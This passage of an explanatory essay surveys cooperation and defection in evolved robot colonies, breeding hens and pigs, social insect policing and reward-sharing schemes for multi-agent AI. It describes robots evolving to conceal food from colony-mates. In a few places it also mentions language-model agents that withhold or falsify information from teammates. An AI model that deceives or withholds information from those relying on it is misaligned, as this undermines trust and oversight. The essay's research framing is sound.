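Ellen and colleagues also describe a six-generation trial at a commercial breeding company. The breeders kept candidate parents in single cages but judged them by how long their relatives survived in family cages of four or five hens. In the three generations that allowed a comparison, lines selected for long survival outlived lines selected for short survival by 26 to 29 days. Compared with unselected hens, the long-survival lines lived 13 and 19 days longer in two generations and 12 days less in the other. The company had to mate its birds before most of the survival data came in, so the breeders had little information to select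 on.

### Aggression towards strangers

Craig and Muir also staged contests between pairs of birds, and the results suggest that selection had not simply made the birds gentle. Hens from the selected line were no less aggressive than control hens. Males from the selected line were more aggressive than control males and usually dominated them.

Chance may explain the males' behaviour, since Muir had only one selected line. But the scoring didn't discourage it either, because the breeders chose males by the egg production and survival of their female relatives, and a male's fights with a stranger affected neither.

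Pigs show a similar split. Ellen and colleagues report an experiment in which breeders selected pigs for one generation by their genetic effect on their pen-mates' growth. The offspring of the better parents bit their pen-mates' ears less and damaged their tails less. But they fought as much as other pigs when first put with strangers, and they grew no faster.

Muir tells of a pig-breeding company, Newsham Hybrids, whose group-selected lines improved quickly in their own pens. New owners preferred pigs that could defend themselves, and they discarded the lines because other pigs beat them up when they were mixed. This is a secondhand account from an advocate of group selection, but it describes a real risk of changing which animals are housed together after selection.

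Muir's method reduced pecking because he scored whole cages, and the pecking happened inside them. A hen that killed a cage-mate lowered her own family's chance of breeding. When hens were tested in single cages, that harm did not affect the score. Even the family-cage score did not include what the hens, or their brothers, might do to birds from elsewhere.

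## Robots that evolved honest or deceptive signals

A group member that knows something the others don't can gain at their expense by misleading them or staying silent. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who doesn't. The sender sends a signal, and the receiver takes an action that affects them both. The more similar their preferences are, the more informative the signal can be.

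Suppose the fact is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to guess it exactly, while the sender wants the guess to be 0.1 too high. If the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would always add 0.1, so the receiver can't trust them. The receiver can still trust a vague report, in which the sender says only whether the number is above or below 0.3. The receiver then guesses the middle of that range, 0.65 or 0.15. A sender whose number is exactly 0.3 would like a guess of 0.4, which is equally far from both guesses, so no sender gains by naming the wrong range. If the sender wants the guess to be too high by 0.25 or more, even vague reports carry no information.

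A full team-level reward gives all members the same interest, which makes honest signals possible but doesn't guarantee them. Sending a signal brings no gain until other members respond to it, and they can't respond until someone sends it.

### Ten robots, food and poison

Highly social animals breed slowly and are hard to keep in a laboratory, so biologists can rarely watch their signals evolve. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, used simulated robots instead. In one-minute trials, colonies of ten searched a three-metre-wide arena that held a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and the robots could tell them apart only at very close range. Robots gained points for time spent at the food and lost points for time spent at the poison. They could also switch on a blue light visible to the others.

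Emitting light carried no direct penalty. But only eight of the ten robots could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed one another away. A robot that attracted others to the food therefore risked losing its place.

Each robot had a genome of 30 numbers that set how its sensors controlled its motors and light. The numbers started out random. In every generation, the program chose 200 of the 1,000 robots as parents, then recombined and slightly mutated their genomes to make the next generation. Under individual selection, the parents were the 200 robots with the highest scores, whichever colonies they came from. Under colony selection, the parents were all the members of the 20 best of the 100 colonies.

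The program also formed new colonies in two ways. It either copied each new genome into ten identical robots, for a relatedness of 1, or distributed 1,000 different genomes among the colonies at random, for a relatedness of 0. Floreano and colleagues ran each of the four combinations 20 times, for 500 generations. They compared the results with those from control colonies with disabled blue lights.

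| Colony members | Parents chosen by | Performance without lights | Effect of having lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Colony score | Highest | Better |
| Identical | Individual score | Middle | Better |
| Unrelated | Colony score | Lowest | Better |
| Unrelated | Individual score | Middle | Worse |

Mitri (2009), in *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, puts the three improvements at between 7.1% and 16.7% and the loss at 4.7%.

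Either high relatedness or colony selection was enough for useful signals to evolve. A robot that attracts others to food can lose its place there. If the robots are genetically identical, the ones that take its place carry the same genome. Under colony selection, as with hens scored by cage rather than individually, losing its place to a colony-mate doesn't reduce a robot's chance of reproducing.

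But colony selection of unrelated robots gave the worst results when there were no lights. As with cages of unrelated hens, the group's score was weak evidence of each member's quality.

Colonies of identical robots under colony selection had no conflict of interest, yet many did not evolve the best signal. In 12 of the 20 runs, the robots lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Colonies that signalled near the food scored about 30% higher, but no run switched to that strategy in the last 200 generations. Changing only the signal, or only the response to it, would have sent robots the wrong way.

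Four runs did switch in the other two treatments where signalling helped. Robots there signalled poison much less consistently, lighting up for about a fifth of their time at the poison compared with 82%, so a population had less to lose by abandoning the signal.

### Hiding the food

When Floreano and colleagues selected unrelated robots individually, the robots tended to light up far from the food. In 17 of the 20 runs, they were still attracted to blue light. The researchers called lighting up away from the food a deceptive strategy that reduced competition there.

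Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) examined this treatment generation by generation in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* and reached a somewhat different explanation. They first made robots light up at random half of the time. As the robots got better at finding food, they gathered around it, so the blue light was brightest there and other robots evolved to approach the light. The light had become a cue, which is information that an individual gives away as a by-product of its behavior.

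They then let the use of the light evolve. The same cue appeared, and it was most informative in generation 16. After that, selection favoured robots that kept their lights off near the food. From about generation 52, robots were much less likely to light up near the food than near the poison, and generally lit up less near the food than anywhere else. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food.

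The robots' behavior looks more like withholding the truth than lying. Mitri writes that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other" but concealed information, although National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* described the finding as deception. Economists also make this distinction. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes one family of models in which people can withhold information but can't lie, and places Sobel and Crawford's model in another. Great tits, which Mitri also discusses, come closer to lying when they give false alarm calls to scare other birds away from crowded food.

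Withholding a signal is deceptive when others rely on it. A robot that uses blue light to find food can miss a crowd of robots that have turned their lights off. A robot that keeps its light off is also defecting, because it keeps its place at the others' expense. Withholding may be harder to detect than lying, because an observer can check a false message against the facts but must know what the sender knew to notice a missing one.

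The robots never completely concealed the food's location. As robots emitted less light near the food, others responded less to light, so lighting up there became less of a disadvantage. Selection against signalling there therefore weakened, and about 11% of robots still had their lights on for more than half of their time at the food. Cutting the mutation rate a hundredfold reduced signalling near the food by a third, but more robots also found the food, and the light remained just as informative.

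Concealment doesn't fully explain why these colonies did worse than colonies without lights, since robots could have evolved to ignore a useless light. Mitri attributes the loss to the 2.3% of robots with the most extreme responses to blue light. These robots scored 0.01 on average, compared with 0.29 for those with the best response. If all the other robots had scored 0.29, this group would have lowered the average by about 2%, less than half of the 4.7% loss. Lights shining away from the food may have caused some of the rest.

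### Between strangers and clones

The 2007 experiment tested only the two extremes of relatedness. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010) tested five levels in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, using groups of eight robots with room for six at the food. They selected parents by individual score at every level and ran each level 30 times. They set the intermediate levels by mixing clones in different proportions. For example, in a group with two sets of three clones and one pair, a robot's groupmate has on average a one-in-four chance of being its clone, so relatedness is 0.25.

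They also measured how reliably the light indicated the food. At each moment before a robot reached the food, they divided its view into four quarters and ranked them from the most blue light to the least. If w_q is the share of time that the food was in the quarter ranked q, reliability is

R = 1 − H / log 4, where H = −(sum of w_q × log w_q over the four ranks).

R is 0 if the food is in each quarter equally often. If it is in the brightest quarter 70% of the time and in each of the others 10%, R is 0.32.

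R is 1 if the food is always in the brightest quarter. It is also 1 if the food is always in the darkest quarter, because a robot could then find the food by heading away from the light. Once receivers adapt, a signal that always misleads is as informative as an honest one. This may be one reason why selection favoured hiding the food's location over pointing away from it.

Reliability rose with relatedness (a correlation of 0.58), and so did performance (0.64). Performance was no better at a relatedness of 1 than at 0.75, so the robots didn't all have to be identical to get the full benefit.

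Signalling seems to explain the improvement. Mitri and colleagues also evolved robots that couldn't see blue light, and their performance did not depend significantly on relatedness. Unrelated robots that could see the light did worse than those that couldn't, and their lights were less reliable. Hiding the food's location brought no advantage when no robot could see the light.

How often robots used their lights did not reliably indicate how honest they were. Groups that signalled more performed better when the robots were identical (correlation 0.88) but worse when they were unrelated (−0.49). In a second set of runs, Mitri and colleagues deducted a few points from robots for using the light. Groups that signalled more then performed better at a relatedness of 0.54 or above, but still performed worse at 0 and 0.25. Counting the messages that AI agents send one another could be similarly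 misleading about their honesty.

### When selecting teams works badly

Clones and colony selection each produced useful signals, but Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) found in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* that the two are not interchangeable. Ten small wheeled robots had to push tokens to a white wall. One robot could move a small token, but a large token needed at least two. The researchers evolved clones and genetically different robots, under individual and team selection, in three tasks.

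| Tokens | Who earned the points | Best teams | Worst teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | The robot that moved the token | Different robots, individual selection | Different robots, team selection |
| Large | Every team member equally | Clones, either kind of selection | Different robots, either kind of selection |
| Both | As above for each kind of token | Clones, either kind of selection | Different robots, either kind of selection |

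Teams of different robots did best with small tokens because each team tested ten genomes at once instead of one. When Waibel and colleagues equalised the number of genomes and the number of tests per genome, this advantage disappeared. Different robots selected as teams still did worst, because the team's score didn't show which members had earned it.

The task with both kinds of token was a social dilemma because a robot could earn points for itself by moving small tokens while still receiving its share for every large token that others moved. Under individual selection, teams of genetically different robots collected most of the small tokens and few of the large ones. Under team selection, they collected a larger proportion of the large tokens, but their total scores were not significantly better. Team selection removed the advantage of defecting, but it chose good genomes so inefficiently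 that the teams gained little.

Waibel and colleagues also changed the rewards partway through a run in which teammates differed from one another and were selected individually. For the first 300 generations, each of the two robots that moved a large token earned 5 points, and the robots collected a higher proportion of large tokens than of small ones. After that, all ten team members earned 1 point for each large token, so the total reward per token stayed at 10 points. Cooperation quickly collapsed and team scores fell.

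Sharing the reward made things worse here because the program shared only the points for large tokens and let each robot keep its points for small ones. A robot's own reward for helping with a large token fell from 5 points to 1, no more than it could earn by moving a small token alone. If the program had shared the points for small tokens too, moving one would no longer have given a robot an advantage over its teammates, although it would still have been hard to select the robots that had done the work.

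Rewarding only the robots that moved the tokens did not make genetically different robots perform as well as clones, even with equal numbers of genomes. Waibel and colleagues suggest that the different robots found coordination harder because each had to work with nine different partners that changed every generation. They call clones a safe choice when a designer doesn't know how much cooperation a task needs. However, none of their tasks rewarded specialisation, and genetically different robots might do better in tasks that do.

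Floreano and Keller, in *Methods for Artificial Evolution of Truly Cooperative Robots*, describe applying this advice to simulated flying robots that had to find rescue workers and connect them by radio. The score was the number of data packets that got through. Because nobody could calculate each robot's contribution, they used related robots and team selection. The evolved teams could find a rescuer and maintain a voice connection.

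### From evolved robots to trained agents

These robots were far simpler than language-model agents. Floreano and Keller point out that the robots couldn't recognise individuals, learn or remember events. They therefore couldn't return favours, build reputations or tailor a lie to a particular listener. Their only signal was an on-off light, so they couldn't make the detailed false claims that language-model agents sometimes make in games. The results show that withholding information doesn't require planning or an intention to deceive, but not how much deception more capable agents would attempt.

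The difference between evolution and reinforcement learning matters most for groups of identical agents. Identical robots evolved useful signals even under individual selection, whereas many of Jha and colleagues' agents stopped sharing their numbers under individual rewards, even though they ran on the same weights. Evolution copies a whole genome, so a genome that makes robots share information also spreads when other robots carrying it find the food. Training on individual rewards does not reinforce an agent's messages for helping its teammates.

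The unrelated robots reached a steady state in which their lights gave away a little information, but learning agents may not settle into stable signalling. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) reports simulations in which reinforcement learners played a version of Sobel and Crawford's game. When the sender's interests differed enough from the receiver's, every simulation ended in a cycle. Senders with some facts to report began copying the signals of senders with other facts, who then switched signals to set themselves apart. If agents trained on partly conflicting rewards behave this way, messages that test as reliable at one point in training may not be reliable later.

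## Policing in bees, wasps and ants

Social insects can act against defectors, unlike the evolved robots, which could do nothing about a colony-mate that kept its light off near the food. Biologists have closely studied one kind of defection, in which workers lay their own eggs.

In bees, wasps and ants, fertilised eggs become females and unfertilised eggs become males. Workers of most species can't mate, but they have working ovaries, so they can still lay eggs that become sons. A worker that lays gains sons but does less foraging and brood care, which harms the whole colony. If many workers lay, the colony also has more male larvae than it can rear.

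Moore and Liebig (2010), in *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant*, distinguish two ways workers stop one another from reproducing. In egg policing, they destroy eggs laid by other workers. In physical policing, they attack workers with active ovaries. Honeybees eat the eggs within hours, according to *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004), while some ants mutilate a worker they catch laying. Attacks can also make a worker's ovaries shrink, as Ratnieks and Wenseleers report in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*. Eating an egg doesn't harm the worker who laid it or stop her from laying another, but it removes what she gained.

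### Why workers eat one another's eggs

Workers help the queen keep her monopoly on reproduction, even though each worker shares more genes with her own son than with any other male in the colony. The explanation depends on how many males the queen has mated with.

A male has no father and only one set of genes, so all his sperm are identical. Two workers with the same father share everything they got from him, which gives them a relatedness of 0.75. Workers with different fathers are related by only 0.25, through their mother. If the queen has mated equally with k males, two workers have the same father with probability 1/k, and their average relatedness is

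r = 1/4 + 1/(2k).

A son inherits half his mother's genes, so a worker's relatedness to another worker's son is half of r, or 1/8 + 1/(4k). Her relatedness to the queen's sons, her brothers, is 0.25 however many mates the queen has, because males have no father.

| Males the queen has mated with | Worker's own son | Another worker's son | Queen's son |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
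| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

When a queen has mated with more than two males, a worker does better if the colony raises the queen's sons instead of other workers' sons, though she would do best if it raised her own. So every worker has a reason both to lay eggs and to eat other workers' eggs. The biologist C. K. Starr suggested this in 1984, and Francis Ratnieks worked it out in a genetic model in 1988.

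Honeybees were a good test because their queens mate with 10 to 20 males. In *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989), Ratnieks and Visscher described experiments in which workers discriminated strongly against male eggs laid by workers. About one male honeybee in a thousand is a worker's son. In later trials, workers' eggs were 98.5% less likely than the queen's to survive a day.

Ratnieks and Wenseleers reject some researchers' suspicion that the bees were only clearing out dead eggs. They note that honeybees leave the queen's dead eggs alone, and that colonies that have lost their queen usually raise a large batch of workers' sons, which shows that workers' eggs can survive.

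### Whether policing stops workers from laying

Policing could do more than destroy eggs. If few of a worker's eggs survive, she may do better by working. To see how much difference this makes, one needs to know how many workers would lay if nobody policed them. Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate this for a large colony in which a laying worker does no other work. More laying workers mean more competition for each place in the brood and fewer workers to feed it. Laying stops being worthwhile once the share of workers that lay reaches

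(1 − r) / (1 + r).

If kinship were the only restraint, 14% of workers would lay eggs when the queen has mated once, and 54% when she has mated ten times. In honeybee colonies with a queen, only between 0.01% and 0.1% of workers lay.

Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004), in *When Resistance Is Useless*, added policing to the calculation. Suppose that no worker lays and one considers starting. If a fraction S of her eggs survives, relative to the queen's, and the queen lays q male eggs for each of hers, she replaces about S/q of the queen's sons with her own. The colony has n workers and loses 1/n of its output because one of them has stopped working. Laying doesn't pay if policing kills more than

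1 − (1 + 4r) × q/n

of workers' eggs. For honeybees, with 35,000 workers, r = 0.3 and q = 25, the threshold is 99.8%. For European hornets, with 400 workers, r = 0.67 and q = 2.5, it is 97.7%. In a larger colony, one worker's labour matters less to the total, so policing must be stricter to make laying unprofitable.

Policing this strict works much like a full team-level reward. A worker who can't raise sons can pass on her genes only by helping the colony produce more offspring. Frank (2003) makes the same point in *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation* about any group whose members have little opportunity to compete with one another.

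In *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) tested the prediction on nine wasp species and the honeybee. They measured policing by how much less likely workers' eggs were to survive than the queen's. They dissected workers to see how many had active ovaries, meaning that the largest egg cell was at least half the size of a mature egg.

| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Active ovaries, queen present | Active ovaries, no queen |
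|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wasp | 0.46 | 100% | 1.6% | 31.7% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Norwegian wasp | 0.71 | 94.1% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Median wasp | 0.71 | 92.6% | 5.7% | 11.3% |
| Tree wasp | 0.68 | 92.2% | 9.3% | 14.3% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| Red wasp | 0.58 | 72.3% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
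| Asian paper wasp | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

Fewer workers had active ovaries where policing was more effective (a correlation of −0.94). More workers had active ovaries where they were more closely related, the opposite of what one would expect if kinship were restraining them. In colonies without a queen, where workers don't police, fewer workers had active ovaries where they were more closely related (−0.79).

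Relatedness and policing are correlated across these ten species, so the comparison can't fully separate their effects. It also can't establish the direction of causation between policing and egg-laying by workers, since workers may find a larger share of the illicit eggs in species where few workers lay them.

The last column compares colonies of the same species. Active ovaries are about 500 times as common among honeybee workers without a queen as among those with one, although relatedness is no lower. But losing the queen changes more than policing. Her scent suppresses workers' ovaries in some species, and a colony that can't replace her will die out, so its workers have little to gain from building it up. Among Norwegian and Saxon wasps, policing killed around nine in ten of the workers' eggs while the queen was there. Removing her still made almost no difference to how common active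 ovaries were, so even policing that strict may be too weak to deter laying.

The calculated thresholds fit honeybees well. Policing falls slightly short of the 99.8% that would make laying pointless, and a few workers still lay, producing about 7% of all male eggs but only 0.1% of adult males. The thresholds fit hornets less well, because 2.8% of workers had active ovaries even though policing just exceeds the threshold.

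### Relatedness or efficiency

European hornet queens mostly mate once, so workers are more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's. Yet workers destroy each other's eggs. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, argue that such cases are common. They collected genetic data on who had produced the males in 50 species of ants, bees and wasps. In 43 of these, workers were more closely related to workers' sons than to the queen's, so based on relatedness alone, workers should have produced most of the males. In 30 of the 43, they produced less than a tenth.

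Across all 50 species, the share of males that were workers' sons did not depend significantly on relatedness, and the slight trend was opposite to what the theory predicted. Unlike earlier comparisons, Hammond and Keller's accounted for closely related species tending to resemble one another. Biologists had first looked for policing in species whose queens mate many times, where the theory predicted it, which made the theory seem better supported than it was.

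Hammond and Keller propose that workers police because unchecked worker laying makes the colony less productive. Suppose the queen has mated once and a worker destroys six eggs laid by other workers, so the colony raises six of the queen's sons instead. The worker loses 0.125 in relatedness for each egg replaced, or 0.75 in total. If most males in the population are queens' sons, the colony could make up for this loss by raising one more new queen, a sister related to the worker by 0.75. A modest gain in output could therefore favor policing even where relatedness opposes it. The theoretical paper *The evolution of queen control over worker reproduction in the social Hymenoptera* agrees that a mutation for policing can spread if it raises colony efficiency enough.

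The survey supports this account only indirectly. Hammond and Keller counted workers' sons, which could be scarce because other workers police laying, because the queen does, or because workers restrain themselves. They didn't measure how much a colony is harmed when workers lay eggs, and they called for more experiments on that.

Wenseleers and Ratnieks replied with a larger analysis, which they summarise in their review. Across 90 species, workers' sons made up an average of 0.14% of males in species where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, and 14% in species where the reverse was true. In a set of 48 species, policing by workers was also more common where relatedness favoured it. Both results held after they allowed for shared ancestry.

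Given the hundredfold difference, relatedness does seem to matter. But even in the species where relatedness favours workers' sons, about 86% of males are the queen's sons. Something else must be limiting workers there, and Ratnieks and Wenseleers accept that much of the variation remains unexplained. The limit comes partly from policing by the queen. She gains by eating workers' eggs however often she has mated, because she is related by 0.5 to her own sons and by only 0.25 to her daughters' sons.

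A single species in which some queens mate once and others several times would give a cleaner test. In 2000, Kevin Foster and Ratnieks reported that Saxon wasps policed only in colonies whose queen had mated several times. Bonckaert, van Zweden and colleagues (2011), in *Colony stage and not facultative policing explains pattern of worker reproduction*, repeated the test in Denmark and found no such relationship. Worker reproduction depended instead on the age of the nest and the position of the brood. Workers' sons made up an average of 57% of the males in small cells and 10% of those in large cells, possibly because the queen can't patrol every part of the nest equally well. The workers' scents didn't reveal how many males had fathered the colony's workers, so the wasps may have been unable to tell whether policing was in their interest. This study is also small, since only 11 of the Danish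 colonies still had a queen.

When a queen mates only once, her workers are more closely related to one another. Davies and Gardner (2018), in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, show mathematically that single mating makes it easier for workers to evolve to give up laying eggs for the colony's benefit, but earlier models found that it discourages them from policing others. Making members of a collective more alike may therefore reduce defection but also make them less ready to stop the defection that remains.

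### What policing depends on

To destroy illicit eggs, workers must first recognise them, which they do by smell. Moore and Liebig tested Florida carpenter ants, whose queens mate once, by giving colonies batches of eggs and counting the survivors after a day. In colonies of more than 1,000 workers, typically every egg laid by the colony's own queen survived and every egg laid by a worker disappeared. In colonies of 60 to 80 workers, 90% of the workers' eggs typically survived.

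The worker-laid eggs came from other colonies, but this explains only part of the destruction, because large colonies typically spared 60% of the eggs from another colony's established queen. Relatedness stays the same as a colony grows, so it can't explain the change in policing either. A young queen's eggs smell almost the same as workers' eggs, so if ants in a small colony destroyed suspicious eggs, they would risk eating the queen's. Small colonies may also have little need to police, because they depend so heavily on each worker that a worker could lose more than she gains by laying eggs. Moore and Liebig found no workers with developed ovaries in such colonies.

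If workers accept eggs by scent, a worker can escape policing by copying the queen's scent. In rare *anarchistic* lines of honeybee, workers lay while the queen is present and many of their eggs survive. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control in social wasps* (Oi, Brown and colleagues, 2020) describes how these workers make more of a queen's glandular scent and lay eggs coated with chemicals like those on a queen's eggs. Workers of the Cape honeybee, from South Africa, can produce daughters without mating. They enter colonies of another subspecies, imitate several of the queen's scents and become "false queens", and the host workers let the intruders' eggs pile up, several to a cell. Researchers haven't identified the substance that marks a queen's eggs in honeybees, so how the mimicry works is still partly a guess.

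Oi and colleagues produced a similar failure in common wasps by treating young workers with a substance that mimics juvenile hormone, which is far more abundant in queens. The treated workers laid more eggs, and the eggs smelled more like a queen's. The statistical results imply that other wasps destroyed about 11% of these eggs within a day in a typical colony, compared with 28% of those of untreated workers.

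The same experiment suggests why more workers don't cheat. If one hormone controls both fertility and scent, a wasp that disguises her eggs will probably smell fertile herself, and other workers could attack her for it. Nobody yet knows whether common wasps attack workers that smell fertile. Peer checks among language-model agents also depend on a mark that is hard to fake.

Some workers avoid policing instead of deceiving the police. Workers of two Asian honeybee species lay eggs in other colonies that have lost their queen. These colonies have stopped policing so that they can raise a last batch of males. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill their own queen, who does the policing.

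Policing must also take little effort, and it works best before the colony has spent much on a defector. Eating a newly laid egg is easy, and the colony has not yet fed the larva. Female larvae are harder to police, because each would gain by becoming a queen but a colony needs very few. Honeybee workers prevent this by controlling the food. A larva in an ordinary cell gets too little to become a queen, and only about 0.01% of females do, compared with the 56% that Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate if larvae could choose. In *Melipona*, a group of stingless bees, queens and workers grow in identical sealed cells, so workers can't control what a larva becomes. Up to 20% of females develop into queens, which matches the calculated share for unrestrained larvae whose mother has mated once. The workers soon kill the surplus queens, but only after the colony has fed thousands of bees that will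 never work for it.

Workers that police others may themselves benefit from defecting. In some species, the workers that eat others' eggs also lay, so they remove competitors' eggs and add their own sons to the brood. This reduces the number of rivals without necessarily reducing the harm to the colony. Honeybees largely avoid the problem because so many workers police that no worker's eggs are likely to survive.

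### When members pay for policing

Policing benefits the whole group but burdens only the member that does it, so members can free-ride on the policing of others. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank modelled this problem in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups* (1995) and explained the result more fully in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary* (1996).

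He began with a group that has no police. Member j of group i competes with intensity z_ij, and the group's average intensity is z_i. The member's fitness is

w_ij = (z_ij / z_i) × (1 − z_i).

The first factor is the member's share of the group's resources, which rises if it competes harder than the others. The second is the amount left to share, which falls as everyone competes harder. Selection settles at a competition intensity of 1 − r, which leaves each member with a fitness of r. Frank's r counts each member as part of its own group, so it is 1/N in a group of N unrelated members. Ten unrelated members would therefore each lose 90% of the fitness they could have had without competition.

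Frank then let members spend effort a_ij on policing, at a cost of c per unit. If the group's average effort is a_i, that fraction of its resources is safe from competition and goes to members in equal shares. Fitness becomes

w_ij = [a_i − c × a_ij + (1 − a_i) × z_ij / z_i] × [1 − (1 − a_i) × z_i].

A small amount of policing can spread from rarity if

r < 1 − c.

If policing uses up a quarter of a member's share (c = 0.25) and r is 0.1, a rare member that polices fully has a fitness of 0.14, compared with 0.10 for everyone else. If r is 0.8, its fitness is 0.72, compared with 0.80 for everyone else. Close relatives already restrain themselves, so policing prevents too little waste to make up for what it uses. Unrelated members lose so much without policing that they are better off even after giving up a quarter of their share to it.

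Low relatedness favors policing for a different reason in Frank's model than in honeybees. Honeybees gain by replacing distant relatives with closer ones. Members of Frank's groups gain because policing stops the group from destroying its own resources, so they can benefit even when nobody is related. The result depends on how destructive competition is without policing. In his model, a large group of unrelated members wastes nearly everything, while honeybee colonies without a queen keep working, but less efficiently. Where defection does less damage, members should be less willing to make sacrifices to prevent it.

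Frank also found that small differences in resources can produce large differences in how much each member polices. A member with α more resources than average puts α/c more effort into policing. With c = 0.1 and an average effort of 0.75, a member with 7.5% more resources than average doubles its effort to 1.5, and a member with 7.5% less does no policing. The members with more resources put their whole surplus into policing, so all members end up with the same fitness.

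## How much reward must be shared: measurements in simulated dilemmas

The members of Frank's groups had to give up resources to police one another. A designer who trains AI agents can instead change their rewards so that defecting no longer pays, and this may not require sharing everything. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculated how much sharing is enough under a scheme they call *reward exchange*, in which every agent has the same retained share s and the other members split the rest of its reward equally. In a group of n agents, each one ends up with

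s × (own reward) + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (total reward of the other members).

Willis and colleagues consider a dilemma resolved when every agent does better by cooperating, whatever the others do. The *self-interest level*, s*, is the largest share s of its own reward that each agent can keep while the dilemma stays resolved. Full team reward is the case s = 1/n, where n is the number of agents.

### The public goods game

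An agent that contributes one token to the public goods game changes its own income by k/n − 1 and every other member's income by k/n. It keeps a fraction s of its own change and receives a fraction (1 − s)/(n − 1) of each of the other n − 1 changes. Its reward after the exchange therefore changes by

s × (k/n − 1) + (1 − s) × k/n = k/n − s.

Contributing pays whenever s is below k/n. The table uses k = 1.6, as in Fehr and Gächter's experiment.

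| Members | Self-interest level (k/n) | Gain per token if s = 0.25 | Gain per token under full team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| 8 | 0.2 | −0.05 | +0.075 |
| 16 | 0.1 | −0.15 | +0.0375 |

Letting each agent keep a quarter of its reward resolves the dilemma for four agents but not for eight or sixteen. A developer who enlarges a team without lowering the share each agent keeps could therefore bring back free-riding.

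It may be easier to set the ratio of the weight on an agent's own reward to the weight on each teammate's. At the self-interest level, this ratio is 2 to 1 in a group of four (0.4 against 0.2) and about 1.7 to 1 in a group of sixteen (0.1 against 0.06). As the group grows, the ratio approaches k, which is 1.6 here, but never falls below it. An agent in a group of any size therefore does better by contributing if its own reward counts no more than 1.6 times as much as each teammate's.

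Under full team reward, the gain from contributing a token is (k − 1)/n. This is positive if k is above 1, but it shrinks as the group grows. A training algorithm has to detect this gain while other members' choices also change the reward. Suppose every member contributes either all 20 tokens or none, at random. In a group of four, one member's choice shifts the shared reward by 3, while the other members' choices make it vary with a standard deviation of 2.6. In a group of sixteen, these figures are 0.75 and 1.45, so the algorithm would need about five times as many rounds as in the group of four to tell equally well whether contributing helps. Multiplying every reward by four wouldn't change this, because the variation would grow by the same factor.

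In some tasks, early contributions achieve more than later ones, so agents that share too little reward for full cooperation can still cooperate partially. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a game in which contributions up to a certain amount earn a higher multiplier than those beyond it. With multipliers of 2.4 and 1.6, four agents will contribute up to that amount when s, the share of its own reward each agent keeps, is between 0.4 and 0.6, and will contribute everything when s is below 0.4.

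### Sharing with the members who help

Splitting the shared reward equally can be wasteful. In one of the games that Willis and colleagues analysed, an agent can either take 1 point for itself or cooperate, which gives the other members 3 points in total. With equal splitting, the self-interest level is

s* = 3 / (3 + (n − 1)).

This is 0.75 for two agents, 0.6 for three and 0.25 for ten. If all members benefit equally from each agent's cooperation, no other way of splitting the reward does better.

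If the agents form a ring and each can help only the next one, the self-interest level under equal splitting still falls as the ring grows, because agents give most of their reward to members who can't help them. But if each agent gives 25% of its reward to the one agent that can help it, it can keep the other 75% whatever the size of the ring. In an intermediate case, where agents affect everyone but affect distant members less, agents in even a very large group can keep about 43% if they share only with their two nearest neighbours. A team of AI agents in which each one's work mostly feeds the next might therefore need less sharing than its size suggests.

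Willis and colleagues found the best pattern of transfers with a standard optimisation method, but the computing time roughly tripled with every added agent. Seventeen agents took 86 seconds on a laptop.

Reward exchange also can't assign different roles to identical agents. In another game, three agents earn 6 points in total if all cooperate and 7 if exactly one defects. Equal sharing can make all three 7-point outcomes stable, but it doesn't determine which agent should defect. A designer can choose the defector and set unequal transfers that make that outcome best for everyone, but each agent can then keep only 3/11 of its reward.

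### Games with many steps

When each agent makes one choice between cooperating and defecting, researchers can calculate the self-interest level with a formula. In a *Markov game*, agents act over many steps and their actions change what happens next, so agents can cooperate to different degrees and researchers have to measure the self-interest level by training them.

Willis and colleagues estimated the self-interest level in three games from Melting Pot, a collection of test environments for multi-agent learning. They first trained a single agent, then added others one at a time, each with its own weights and its own reward. Once the group was complete, they lowered s in steps and trained for another 9,000 episodes at each step. They started with selfish agents because, if such agents become cooperative at some value of s, selfish behaviour is probably no longer stable there. Their estimate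 was the largest s at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best total at any s.

In *Commons Harvest*, seven agents pick apples from six patches. Apples grow back faster when more of them remain, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. The agent that picks an apple gets the whole reward, while everyone loses from slower growth. In *Clean Up*, which also has seven agents, apples grow only if the agents keep a river clean, but they earn rewards only for picking. The table shows average total rewards over five training runs.

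| Share kept (s) | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | | 4,313 |

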